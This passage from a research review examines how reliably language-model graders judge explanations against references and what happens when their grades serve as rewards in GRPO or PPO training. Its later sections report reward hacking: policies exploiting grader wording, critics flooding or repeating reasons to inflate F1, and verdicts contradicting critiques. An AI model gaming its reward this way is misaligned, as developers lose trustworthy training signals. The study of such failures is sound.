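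Much stronger models still mishandle negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers were the same as when the question had no "not" (here, Madrid). The study tested answering rather than grading, but a grader that overlooks a "not" in a candidate explanation would make the same kind of mistake.

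### Small edits that change a reason

An explanation can go wrong in all these ways while keeping most of the reference's words. Here are six edits to the Oslo reference, which says that the noon sun stands lower in January, so its light spreads over more ground, and the ground and air warm up less:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Negation | "The noon sun stands lower then, so its light spreads over no more ground ..." |
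| Reversed cause and effect | "The ground and the air above it warm up less then, so the noon sun stands lower ..." |
| Swapped roles | "The noon sun stands lower in July than in January, so its light ..." |
| Changed quantity | "The noon sun stands lower then, so its light spreads over less ground ..." |
| Dropped condition | "The noon sun stands lower, so its light ..." (no longer tied to January) |
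| Right topic, wrong mechanism | "The noon sun stands lower then, so it is farther away, and the ground ..." |

Several studies have tested graders on edits like these, though with somewhat different tasks. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven language models grade whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. They made small edits meant to strengthen the claim, and kept only those that at least two of three human annotators agreed had done so. As a control, they made edits that changed the wording or layout but not the meaning. The graders gave scores, and the team set each grader's cut-off so that its verdict changed on at most one in ten of the control edits.

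| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Drop a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a standing property | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | No | 8.4% |
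| Change the register | No | 5.3% |
| Change the format | No | 2.9% |

On average, the graders missed about two-thirds of the changes in meaning. All seven were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more cases than when it had been made more certain. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of the changes, and Llama 4 Scout caught 9%. A strong grader asked directly about the change could do much better, because most of the seven were their makers' smaller models and some may have lowered their scores slightly without crossing the cut-off. Still, an expert's reason is often true only with a qualifier such as "may" or "in cold water", and these graders usually accepted explanations that left it out.

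Graders do far better when they see the sound and flawed versions side by side. For *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write two explanations for each of about 2,100 questions. One was correct and three to five sentences long, and the other was a version of it with one planted error, which was an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or an omission. Seven graders had to pick the better version, and most were right more than 90% of the time on most kinds of error. This task is easier than matching, so the results don't show that graders would catch errors such as reversed logic when comparing an explanation with a reference. Guessing gets 50% when there are two versions to choose from, and a grader that scores one candidate against a reference has no sound version in similar words to compare it with, unless the candidate follows the reference closely.

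Omissions didn't follow the same pattern as the other errors, so a developer can't assume that the most accurate grader overall will also be the best at catching a dropped condition. On the 245 items that at least one grader got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, 89.7%, but scored 59.2% on omissions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.5% overall and about 70% on omissions. On a separate hard set, which the team made without looking at which items the graders had failed, the two graders that were best at noticing omissions were among the worst three overall.

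The instructions matter at least as much as the model. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested three prompts on chains of reasoning with known errors. Graders caught more than 75% of contradictions and invented facts with every prompt, but only 31% of omissions with a generic prompt. A prompt that listed the types of error raised this to 79%, without more false alarms on sound chains. A prompt that asked about omissions in particular reached 90%, but false alarms rose from 20% to 50%, and the graders got worse at spotting the other errors.

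Older results by type of error are useful mainly for comparison. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), one grader missed 47% of wrong names, 55% of wrong numbers and 57% of steps in the wrong order, even when mentioning the error in its comments counted as catching it. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) found that graders had more difficulty with false information when the change was subtler. More recent graders have improved on these errors, but the older results can help decide which ones to test first.

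Of these studies, *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) has the task closest to matching. Two graders compared original restaurant reviews with versions that crowd workers had edited to try to change what they said about the food or the service. According to the majority of human labels, the edit failed to do this in 89 of the 529 pairs, and the graders rejected 84% of these failures. But whether a reviewer liked the food is easier to check than why something happened. None of these studies includes a separate detection rate for swapped roles, or for a mechanism that is wrong but on the right topic. The second gap is serious because a policy that half understands a subject seems especially likely to produce that kind of explanation.

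### Rejecting a sound paraphrase

A grader can also wrongly reject an explanation that matches the reference. Suppose a candidate answer to the Oslo question is "January: lower solar elevation at noon, hence less energy per unit area." This gives the expert's reason more briefly and in more technical terms. A strict grader might reject it for leaving out the ground and the air. If it does, GRPO makes such answers rarer and favours candidates that stay close to the reference's wording.

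Plain rewording seems to cause strong graders little trouble. *Brittlebench* (2026) used GPT-5 to check 2,400 altered versions of benchmark questions, and it found a change in meaning in only five. People also checked some of these versions, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. If GPT-5 accepted nearly all of those too, most of the disagreements must have been over versions that it accepted and people rejected. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 accepts paraphrases, but weak evidence that it notices when a paraphrase changes the meaning.

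In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested how rewording students' short science answers affected Qwen 2.5-72B's grading of them against a reference answer. Before any rewording, the model's yes-or-no verdicts agreed with the human labels 76% of the time. Paraphrasing the answers made almost no difference, and automatic synonym replacement did the most harm. But some of the replacements changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so it was reasonable to reject those answers.

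The controls used by Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much order and style matter. Reordering changed the verdict 8.4% of the time, and changing the register did so 5.3% of the time. But they chose their cut-offs to keep such changes rare, so a grader with default settings could be less stable. Some instability is noise. When the two graders of restaurant reviews were given pairs they had already accepted, unchanged but in a new order, they accepted only 86% to 94% of them again.

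Changes in length are harder to study because people disagree about whether they alter the meaning. Chen and colleagues also tried adding short descriptive phrases, such as a more precise name for something in the claim. They intended these additions to preserve the meaning, but one annotator thought most of them changed the claim and the other two thought almost none did, so the team excluded them. Shortening raises a similar problem. For *German4All* (2025), a dataset of German texts rewritten at different reading levels, the model grader was stricter about lost information in the simpler versions. Simplifying a text usually removes something, so some of the grader's rejections were probably right.

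This kind of error can be common when grading short answers. A mostly rule-based checker studied in *TinyV* (2025) failed to recognise correct answers to 40,000 of 95,000 mathematics prompts, usually because of differences in language, format or notation. Model graders are usually more flexible, but *Checking the Checkers* cites one reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that rejected 39.2% of correct responses while accepting only 2.0% of wrong ones. It also cites a language-model grader that rejected 16.2% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are no comparable rates for how often graders reject explanations for being shorter or more technical.

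Training a model to reject hypotheses that don't follow can make it reject ones that do. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MultiNLI with HANS-like examples added, withholding some sentence types. The added examples included passives where the hypothesis didn't follow. When BERT was then tested on passives where it did follow, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor advised the lawyer", it got every one wrong. It had apparently learned to treat a passive as a sign that the hypothesis doesn't follow. A test set for graders therefore needs both near-copies with a different meaning, as in PAWS, and paraphrases with few words in common, which *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) set out to collect.

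### Do these tests exaggerate?

Adversarial NLI makes models look worse than they are on ordinary text. Each round's test set contains only items that fooled that round's model, so the first-round BERT model scores 0% on its own test set by design. Even though people were trying to fool the model, only 18% of the examples they wrote in the first round were confirmed errors, and only 8% and 9% in the next two. The 245 items in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* that at least one grader got wrong have a similar bias, because they exclude every item that all seven graders got right. The separate hard set avoids this bias because the team made it without looking at the graders' errors.

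Although the items in HANS and PAWS weren't selected by whether a particular model failed on them, both datasets contain far more misleading pairs than ordinary text does. The overlap shortcut is right on 89% of the relevant MultiNLI examples and 50% of the HANS ones. Some apparent errors also aren't errors. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong and found every one open to interpretation.

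This is a good objection if a developer wants to grade a fixed set of ordinary explanations, because a grader that fails on rare cases will still be right most of the time. In training, though, the mix of candidates changes in response to the grader. Suppose a grader accepts 60% of explanations with cause and effect reversed and 5% of other non-matching ones. If reversals make up 1% of the non-matching candidates, the grader's false positive rate is about 5.6%, and a test on ordinary candidates would hardly reveal the problem. But every accepted reversal earns reward, so training could make reversals more common. If they rose to half of the non-matching candidates, the same grader would have a false positive rate of 32.5%.

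The writers in Adversarial NLI worked in a similar way. After each attempt, they saw the probability the model gave each label and could revise the hypothesis and try again. In the second and third rounds, they made 6.4 attempts per passage on average. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of producing a confirmed error, ten attempts would produce at least one 57% of the time. A policy makes many thousands of attempts and also gets feedback on each one. GRPO reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so it can produce explanations that fool the grader without any intent to deceive.

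Some evidence suggests that policies learn to exploit wording during training. *Checking the Checkers* describes a policy trained with GRPO against a reward model that scored its reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. However, a policy can only be rewarded for errors it writes, and many adversarial items are too contrived to appear in its outputs. Edits that a half-informed student might make, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a condition, therefore deserve more weight in a test than a pun on "laid waste".

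## Do graders follow the reference or their own knowledge?

While the reference is correct, a grader's own knowledge usually leads to the same verdict as comparing the two texts, so an ordinary test can't show which of the two it used. A wrong reference can. Suppose again that the expert had blamed Oslo's cold January on the Earth's distance from the sun. A grader could apply any of three standards:

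| Reference | Candidate | Match only | Truth only | Match and truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun's angle (true) | Sun's angle | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Sun's angle (true) | Distance | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Distance (false) | Sun's angle | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Distance (false) | Distance | Accept | Reject | Reject |

A grader can judge an explanation by whether it matches the reference, whether it is true, or whether it is both. With the true reference, all three standards give the same verdicts. With the false one, if the grader is supposed to judge the match, checking only the match gets both cases right, checking only truth gets both wrong, and requiring a match and truth gets one right.

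### Swapping the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran this experiment on short factual answers. One question was who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and the reference answer was Gianluigi Buffon. In a "random swap", the team replaced the reference with an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, here a person called Joyce John II. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer, here the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference. Pairing the original and swapped references with both answers gives four cases with known labels, and people checked them by hand.

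For each reference, accuracy is the share of correct verdicts over the two answers. The team's measure is the difference:

accuracy gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference

A grader that uses only the reference has a gap of zero. These are the results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns give the share of answers that each grader accepted when the reference was the swapped one:

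| Grader | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted: false but matching | Accepted: true but not matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o accepted matching and non-matching answers about equally often, so its verdicts showed almost nothing about whether an answer matched. It rejected most answers of both kinds, as a grader would if it required an answer to both match the reference and be true. Llama 3.3 accepted the true answer almost twice as often as the matching one, which is closer to grading on truth alone. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B recognised nearly every match, but it also accepted a quarter of the true answers that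 didn't match.

SciQ with random swaps is the hardest condition for most of the graders. Many of these references are absurd (one names Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*), and a grader that doesn't follow them is arguably treating them as clerical errors. An expert's real mistakes would look more like the plausible swaps, which caused much smaller losses. GPT-4o fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on SciQ and from 97.8% to 87.0% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Llama 3.3 lost 13 points on SciQ and almost nothing on PopQA. GPT-4o's losses would still spoil many training groups.

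### Why belief gets in the way

A grader's "belief" here is the answer it gives when asked the question without a reference. To test whether belief caused the failures, Lee and colleagues collected questions on which a grader's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the grader's answer the new reference. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, the gap almost vanished. The graders could evidently apply a replacement reference when it matched their own answer.

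On the control questions, the original reference contradicted the grader's own answer. If any disagreement were enough to make a grader less accurate, it should have done worse with the original reference than with the new one, and the gap should have been clearly negative. It likely wasn't because graders tend to get a question wrong when they are unsure of the answer or when two answers are defensible. For example, the original reference for the separation of church and state was "separationism", and GPT-4o answered "secularism". So the strength of the grader's belief seems to matter more than whether it disagrees with the reference. Consistent with this, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, and larger when the swapped-in person was famous than when the person was obscure.

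Earlier work found the same tendency in judgments of entailment, which a grader has to make when deciding whether an explanation matches a reference. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) first asked three models whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, with no premise. They then gave each hypothesis a premise with the same names but a randomly chosen predicate. One model, for example, had to say whether "George Bush resided in Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". It doesn't, and a hand check found that only about one in ten of the random premises happened to entail its hypothesis. The models were still 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to answer "entailment" when they had earlier labelled the hypothesis true. They were drawing on what they remembered from their general training, whereas the partial-input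 baselines trained on SNLI had learned the habits of that dataset's writers.

All three models are now old, and they did little better than chance without worked examples. More recent studies suggest the tendency hasn't gone away. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that most of the models it tested reasoned better when the logical conclusion was also believable. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise a belief when new evidence conflicts with it, and found a statistically significant bias towards the old belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. But with at least 9,000 judgments per model, even a slight bias would be statistically significant, so we can infer little about the size of the bias from that count.

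This bias should matter more for explanations than for short answers. If the reference for a short question is correct, a true answer nearly always matches it, so the grader's own beliefs do no harm. But an explanation can be true without matching a correct reference, as with the short-days explanation for Oslo. A grader that relies on its own knowledge could accept that explanation, which is the same error the thinking version of Qwen3-30B made on a quarter of the relevant SciQ cases.

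### Do stronger graders follow the reference?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem doesn't shrink with capacity. Parameter counts support them. For the 7-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the gap on SciQ with random swaps was 42, 49 and 58 points. Other results in the same paper point the other way:

| Grader | Gap without thinking | Gap with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3 | 40.0 |
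| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 13.8 |

Among the thinking versions, the larger model did far better, and it also did better on the other three datasets. GPT-5, which also reasons before it answers, lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. The paper's statement that all graders suffered "substantial" drops is therefore wrong for its strongest grader. The results suggest that more parameters alone don't help, but that a large model trained to reason mostly follows the reference. The models differ in more than reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from reasoning.

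Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not reliably make it follow the reference. Its gap on SciQ fell from 22 to 18 points with plausible swaps but rose from 49 to 66 with random ones. The team read 50 outputs in which the request had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to override the reference. Explicitly telling it to judge only by the reference reduced the gap with random swaps to 34 points, which is still large.

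There seems to be no published swap test of the graders that have replaced GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. The nearest evidence is in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), which mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The paper examined 26 answers that a benchmark's reference-based labels marked as wrong but human annotators judged to be right after checking the facts. Graders that saw only the references gave these answers an average score of about 0.3 out of 1, while graders that also had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Without retrieved facts, then, the newer graders mostly followed the references, at least on questions where their own knowledge may have been weak.

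### When the reference is wrong

A grader that follows a wrong reference repeats the reference's mistake. If the grader overrules the reference, its verdict may be correct, but it measures whether the explanation is true rather than whether it matches the reference. That verdict is also only as reliable as the grader's knowledge, and a developer whose grader was reliably right without a reference would hardly need one. In the swap experiments, the graders counted as failing were usually right about the facts. A developer who wants true explanations might even prefer a grader that, like GPT-4o, tends to reject false answers that match the reference.

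How much this matters depends on how often references are wrong, and in difficult subjects they can be wrong very often. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six benchmarks. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-written questions, they reviewed the 98 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed 86 of these failures to benchmark errors, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Benchmark errors include ambiguous questions and missing assumptions as well as wrong reference answers. The 86 flawed questions are more than four in ten of the 202 in the set, and there may be others among the questions the physicists didn't review.

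The 98 cases are not a fair sample of references, because cases that a strong model repeatedly fails are more likely to have bad references. The better the model being graded, the more likely it is that a disagreement with the reference comes from an error in the reference.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*, with solutions by experts in each area. They expected a language-model grader to add errors of its own, so they asked for numerical answers that they could check directly against the reference. A grader's own knowledge therefore could not affect the result. This check first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. When the experts rechecked these problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected solution each time. Its final score was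 49 out of 50.

Strict matching did some good here because it exposed each conflict as a disagreement that an expert could investigate. A grader that overruled the reference without flagging the conflict would have given the right marks but left the faulty solutions in place. But strict matching helps only if someone reviews the disagreements, and training produces far too many to review. It also misses any mistake the model shares with the expert, because their answers agree and nobody has a reason to check them.

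People can also defer too much to a reference. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), which tests memory of long conversations, describes a question whose reference gave an inconsistent day of the week. Two human annotators followed the reference and marked a correct answer wrong. The language-model grader checked the conversation, accepted the answer and pointed out the inconsistency. That verdict counts as an error when graders are measured by agreement with people. But the grader relied on the conversation, which is a much better basis for overruling a reference than a remembered fact.

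Developers don't always tell a grader whether to follow the reference or its own knowledge. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) prompts GPT-5.6 Luna to judge whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer". No answer can meet both conditions if the reference is wrong. In one prompt, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) has the grader judge only which of two outputs is more similar to the reference. The grader doesn't have to judge correctness, but it is told to compare style too, which would count against a good paraphrase.

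*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, uses a grader that gives separate marks for whether the final answer is correct, whether the reasoning follows a path equivalent to the reference solution, and whether that reasoning supports the answer. A correct explanation that differs from the reference can therefore be recorded as correct but non-matching. The study reports that two graders agreed closely on whether the answer was correct, which is the easiest of these marks to give.

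### When the reference is incomplete

Omissions in the references may be a bigger problem than outright mistakes. In the benchmark that Feng and colleagues examined, about 4% of the answers labeled correct based on the references were factually wrong, but about 30% of those labeled incorrect were right. In an earlier set of 624 answers, a yes-or-no grader that used the references accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones, mostly because the references left something out. Matching the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was true, but failing to match was much weaker evidence that it was false.

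Their remedy has the grader accept any answer that matches a reference and check the rest against facts from a separate search that used only the question. On new answers, this reduced the average of the wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance rates to 7.7%, from 11.2% for the best ordinary grader. It wrongly rejected fewer answers but wrongly accepted more (7.3% against 2.7%, counting partial scores). It also measures whether an answer is true rather than whether it matches the reference, so it would accept the short-days explanation.

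Explanations leave much more room for omissions than names and dates do. The closest evidence comes from news summaries, where Kumar and colleagues asked a grader to find sentences that misreported an article. With the article alone, the grader wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When the team added a good human-written summary alongside the article, that rose to 70%, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.62. The grader apparently treated anything missing from the reference summary as an error. On questions with a single right answer, adding the reference improved balanced accuracy by about 0.05. The team concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and makes grading worse when it is one of many acceptable answers.

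That experiment tested one grader on one set of summaries, and the task was to check facts rather than to judge a match. The result is nearly the reverse of the failure on SciQ, where graders gave the reference too little weight. Prior beliefs may again explain the difference. A grader has strong prior beliefs about school science but usually none about what a particular news story contained, so it has little that could conflict with the reference. The same team found signs that a grader can rely on prior beliefs when it has no reference. A grader that saw only answers flagged 20% of the correct ones. When it also saw the questions, it flagged 54%, perhaps because it produced its own answer to each question and compared the two. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is tentative.

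How a grader reads an incomplete reference can matter more than the reference itself. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to give short answers or say "I don't know". On one dataset, a program that looked for the reference strings rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, often because the wording differed. A Llama model trained on the program's verdicts declined to answer 70% of new questions and scored 59.8 out of 100, slightly below its score before training (61.1). When a language model graded with the same references instead, the score was 65.1. This grader could recognise answers that the references implied but didn't state. Because the answers were short, these results don't show whether it could do the same for a missing step in an explanation.

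Nobody seems to have run the swap experiment on explanations. The four Oslo cases would be a start, but an expert's explanation is more likely to contain one false step among several true ones than to be false throughout. A grader could follow the reference on the true steps and depart from it on the false one, and a single verdict wouldn't reveal this. A useful test would plant one error in each reference explanation and have the model grade three candidates, one that repeats the error, one that corrects it, and one that gives a different but true reason. The test would need both errors that the grader can recognise and errors that it can't, since the results on short answers suggest that the two kinds will produce opposite mistakes.

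## What happens to explanations when the grade is the reward?

Five teams have trained models on grades like these. Pappone and colleagues trained a model to explain exam questions. The other four teams trained critics, which are reward models that compare two responses, write a critique and name the better one. Each of these teams then used its finished critic to train another model, the downstream policy.

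Rewarding critics for reasons that matched the references brought their reasons closer to the references in all four critique studies. The effect on their verdicts is less certain, and no team tested whether the reasons became more faithful.

### Closer to the references

Wang, Liu and colleagues split the human comments in HelpSteer3 into atomic reasons, then used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B as critics on the dataset. They rewarded one copy of each critic only for the right verdict, and the other with the verdict score multiplied by the average precision of its reasons. A fast Qwen3 model matched the reasons during training, and DeepSeek-R1 matched them in the final test.

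Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as critics with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their data combined HelpSteer3 with general, coding and mathematics preferences, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference justification for every example. They trained two copies of each critic. One received a reward of 1 whenever its verdict was correct, while the other received it only if GPT-OSS-120B also judged that its reasons matched the reference.

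| Measure | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Right verdicts with matching reasons, Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 55.4% | 65.4% |
| Right verdicts with matching reasons, Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 53.1% | 70.8% |

The top two rows come from Wang, Liu and colleagues, and the bottom two are Lai and colleagues' results on HelpSteer3. Training only on the verdict made the reasons worse in three of the four rows and barely changed them in the fourth.

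The creative-writing set, which different annotators had labelled, is a harder test because the critic hadn't trained on it. The gain there was only 1.4 points on 207 cases, which could be noise. Rewarding the reasons prevented the 7-point loss that came with verdict-only training, but most of what the critic learned about human reasons doesn't seem to have carried over to a new kind of text.

Verdict-only training also raised the share of the critic's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other from 17.8% to 62.0%, based on DeepSeek-R1's check of individual reasons for faults. The critic seemed to pick a winner first and then praise it. When the reward also counted matches with human reasons, this share fell to 0.05%, and 98.7% of the reasons cited concrete evidence. But this critic recovered only 37% of the human reasons, so it had learned what a good reason looks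 like better than it had learned which reasons people would give. The grading scale encourages this by giving 0 to vague reasons.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar change in wording. Their critic used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a verdict-only critic. Their critic also wrote "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. It may have found more real faults or just picked up the annotators' harsher tone.

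Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The phrase usually refers to a model with aims of its own that behaves well in training so that its developers won't change it. Their experiments don't test for that. A critic that praises emojis instead of counting characters has taken a shortcut, which we can explain without a hidden aim.

### Do the verdicts improve too?

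Developers can check a verdict against a known label without a grader, so verdict accuracy is a more independent measure than how well the explanation matches the reference. In the MetaJudge study, rewarding the reasons raised accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller critic and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger one. (The second gain is 6.3 points, although the paper reports that both exceed 7.) On RM-Bench, which tests whether a critic notices subtle errors, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points.

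Wang, Wang and colleagues trained critics with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 164,000 pairs of responses. Only the pairs from HelpSteer3 had human critiques. For the rest, the team trained another model to predict how well a critique would have matched a human one, and kept updating that model during training. They report that the 7-billion-parameter critic averaged 64.8% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the reward for reasons. But the seven scores they list for the critic trained with that reward average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. That critic did better on all seven benchmarks.

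Li and colleagues tested several rewards on the same two critics, again averaging accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdict × average precision | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Verdict + bonus if F1 is above 0.5 | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Verdict + Keypoint-F1, full EnGRICH method | 69.2% | 70.3% |

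The third row is the MetaJudge reward and the fourth is the reward from Wang, Wang and colleagues. Neither clearly beat the plain verdict reward, which weakens the case that matching human reasons improves verdicts. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the MetaJudge reward, because it requires human critiques, which limited Li and colleagues to 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs.

EnGRICH's lead of about 3 points doesn't come only from its reward. When all eight critiques in a group reach the wrong verdict, the method shows the critic which key points one of them missed or got wrong, and lets it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the old one. Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, and averaging their seven scores for each version of the Gemma critic gives:

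| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% |
| No second attempt | 69.3% |
| No reward for key points | 68.2% |
| Key points used only where human critiques exist | 67.4% |
| Model that writes the key points not updated | 66.7% |

The reward for key points therefore accounts for about 2 points. Rewarding key points only on the fifth of the data that had human critiques brought no gain over the plain verdict reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave a bonus for matching reasons on the pairs with human critiques and rewarded only the verdict on the others. Their critic did worse than with no bonus, which they attribute to the conflict between the two rewards.

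The last row suggests that weak references can do harm. When the model that wrote the key points had no further training, the critic did slightly worse than one never rewarded for its reasons.

### An embedding reward against a grader

Pappone and colleagues trained an Italian version of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on textbooks and tutors' explanations. They then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO, varying the reward for the explanation but keeping the rewards for the right answer and format. Three small language models compared the resulting explanations on logic, mathematics and physics questions, and the team converted the models' preferences into Elo ratings.

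| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554 |
| Embedding similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| No GRPO | 1485 |
| Language-model grader | 1481 |

A lead of 74 points means that the judges would prefer the embedding-trained model's explanation to the grader-trained model's about 60% of the time. The grader reward did no better than skipping GRPO. ROUGE-L did better than the grader reward, even though it ranks the Oslo reversal above the paraphrase. All three rewards led to about 58% accuracy on the questions, so the difference was in the explanations.

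One possible cause is that an embedding gives every explanation a slightly different score. A grader that uses only a few grades often gives all six explanations in a group the same grade, and those grades then give GRPO no training signal. But a stronger grader or a better prompt might have changed the result. The judges were also language models, and an explanation they prefer may not teach a student more.

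The ratings also varied more for the grader-trained model. The paper describes this variation in one place as between repeated evaluations and in another as between judges. Neither kind is evidence that training with a grader is less stable, which could only be tested by repeating the training.

### Floods, repeats and contradictions

In several runs, the reward rose but the critiques didn't improve, which researchers call reward hacking. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded recall, the critic listed many more points in its critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. A perfect grader wouldn't have prevented this, because a longer list does recover more of the expert's reasons. Switching to F1 removed most of the incentive to add points, because F1 falls as unmatched reasons increase.

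The MetaJudge reward doesn't penalize extra reasons at the end of a list, but the critics' outputs in Li and colleagues' comparison were of similar length, so a score with this weakness doesn't always lead to flooding.

F1 failed later in training. The critiques became extremely long and repetitive, and the reward for reasons rose while the reward for verdicts fell. Repetition shouldn't raise F1, because a grader that merges duplicates counts the point once, and one that counts them separately should lower the precision. So the grader, or the model that predicted its scores, must have been making mistakes. For example, suppose a human critique has four reasons. If the critic gives one of them, its F1 is 2/(1 + 4) = 0.4, too low for the bonus. If the critic writes that reason four times and the grader pairs each copy with a different human reason, F1 is 1.0.

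Wang, Wang and colleagues responded by telling the grader to look for repetition first and give 0 if it found any. This deals with the error they had noticed, but a critic could still exploit other errors the grader makes.

Wang, Liu and colleagues caused a different failure when they rewarded a critic only for its reasons. The critic began to give verdicts that contradicted its critique. It could list four faults in one response and then choose that response without losing any reward. Multiplying the score for the reasons by the score for the verdict fixed this, because a wrong verdict then earned no reward.

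The teams could recognise these failures because they could check something besides the grade, such as benchmark scores or the verdict. When an explanation doesn't lead to a checkable answer, a team could go much longer mistaking a flood of points for progress.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested giving a bonus for matching reasons even when the verdict was wrong. Average accuracy in their listed scores fell only from 63.4% to 62.8%. But late in training, the match with human critiques stopped improving and sometimes declined, so withholding the bonus when the verdict is wrong seems to matter more in long runs.

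Making the bonus small doesn't necessarily limit the grader's influence. Suppose all eight critiques in a group reach the right verdict and the grader accepts the reasons in four of them. With a bonus of λ, four critiques earn 1 and four earn 1 + λ. The average is 1 + λ/2 and the standard deviation is λ/2, so the advantages are −1 and +1 for any λ above zero. In such groups, the grader's verdicts alone determine which critiques training reinforces, and a bonus of 0.01 has the same effect as a bonus of 1.

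Li and colleagues subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation. With λ = 0.5, the advantages in this example would be −0.25 and +0.25, so the size of the bonus does matter. They used the same scaling to test the reward from Wang, Wang and colleagues, whose method divides by the standard deviation. The bonus therefore had less influence in the comparison than in the original study, which may partly explain why it achieved so little.

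### How independent are the gains?

The measured improvement in reasons depends heavily on graders like the ones used in training. In Lai and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and graded the finished critics. The team chose GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader because its verdicts were the closest to Gemini 3 Pro's among the four models they tried. A critic that only learned to argue like Gemini 3 Pro would therefore have scored well in both training and the final evaluation.

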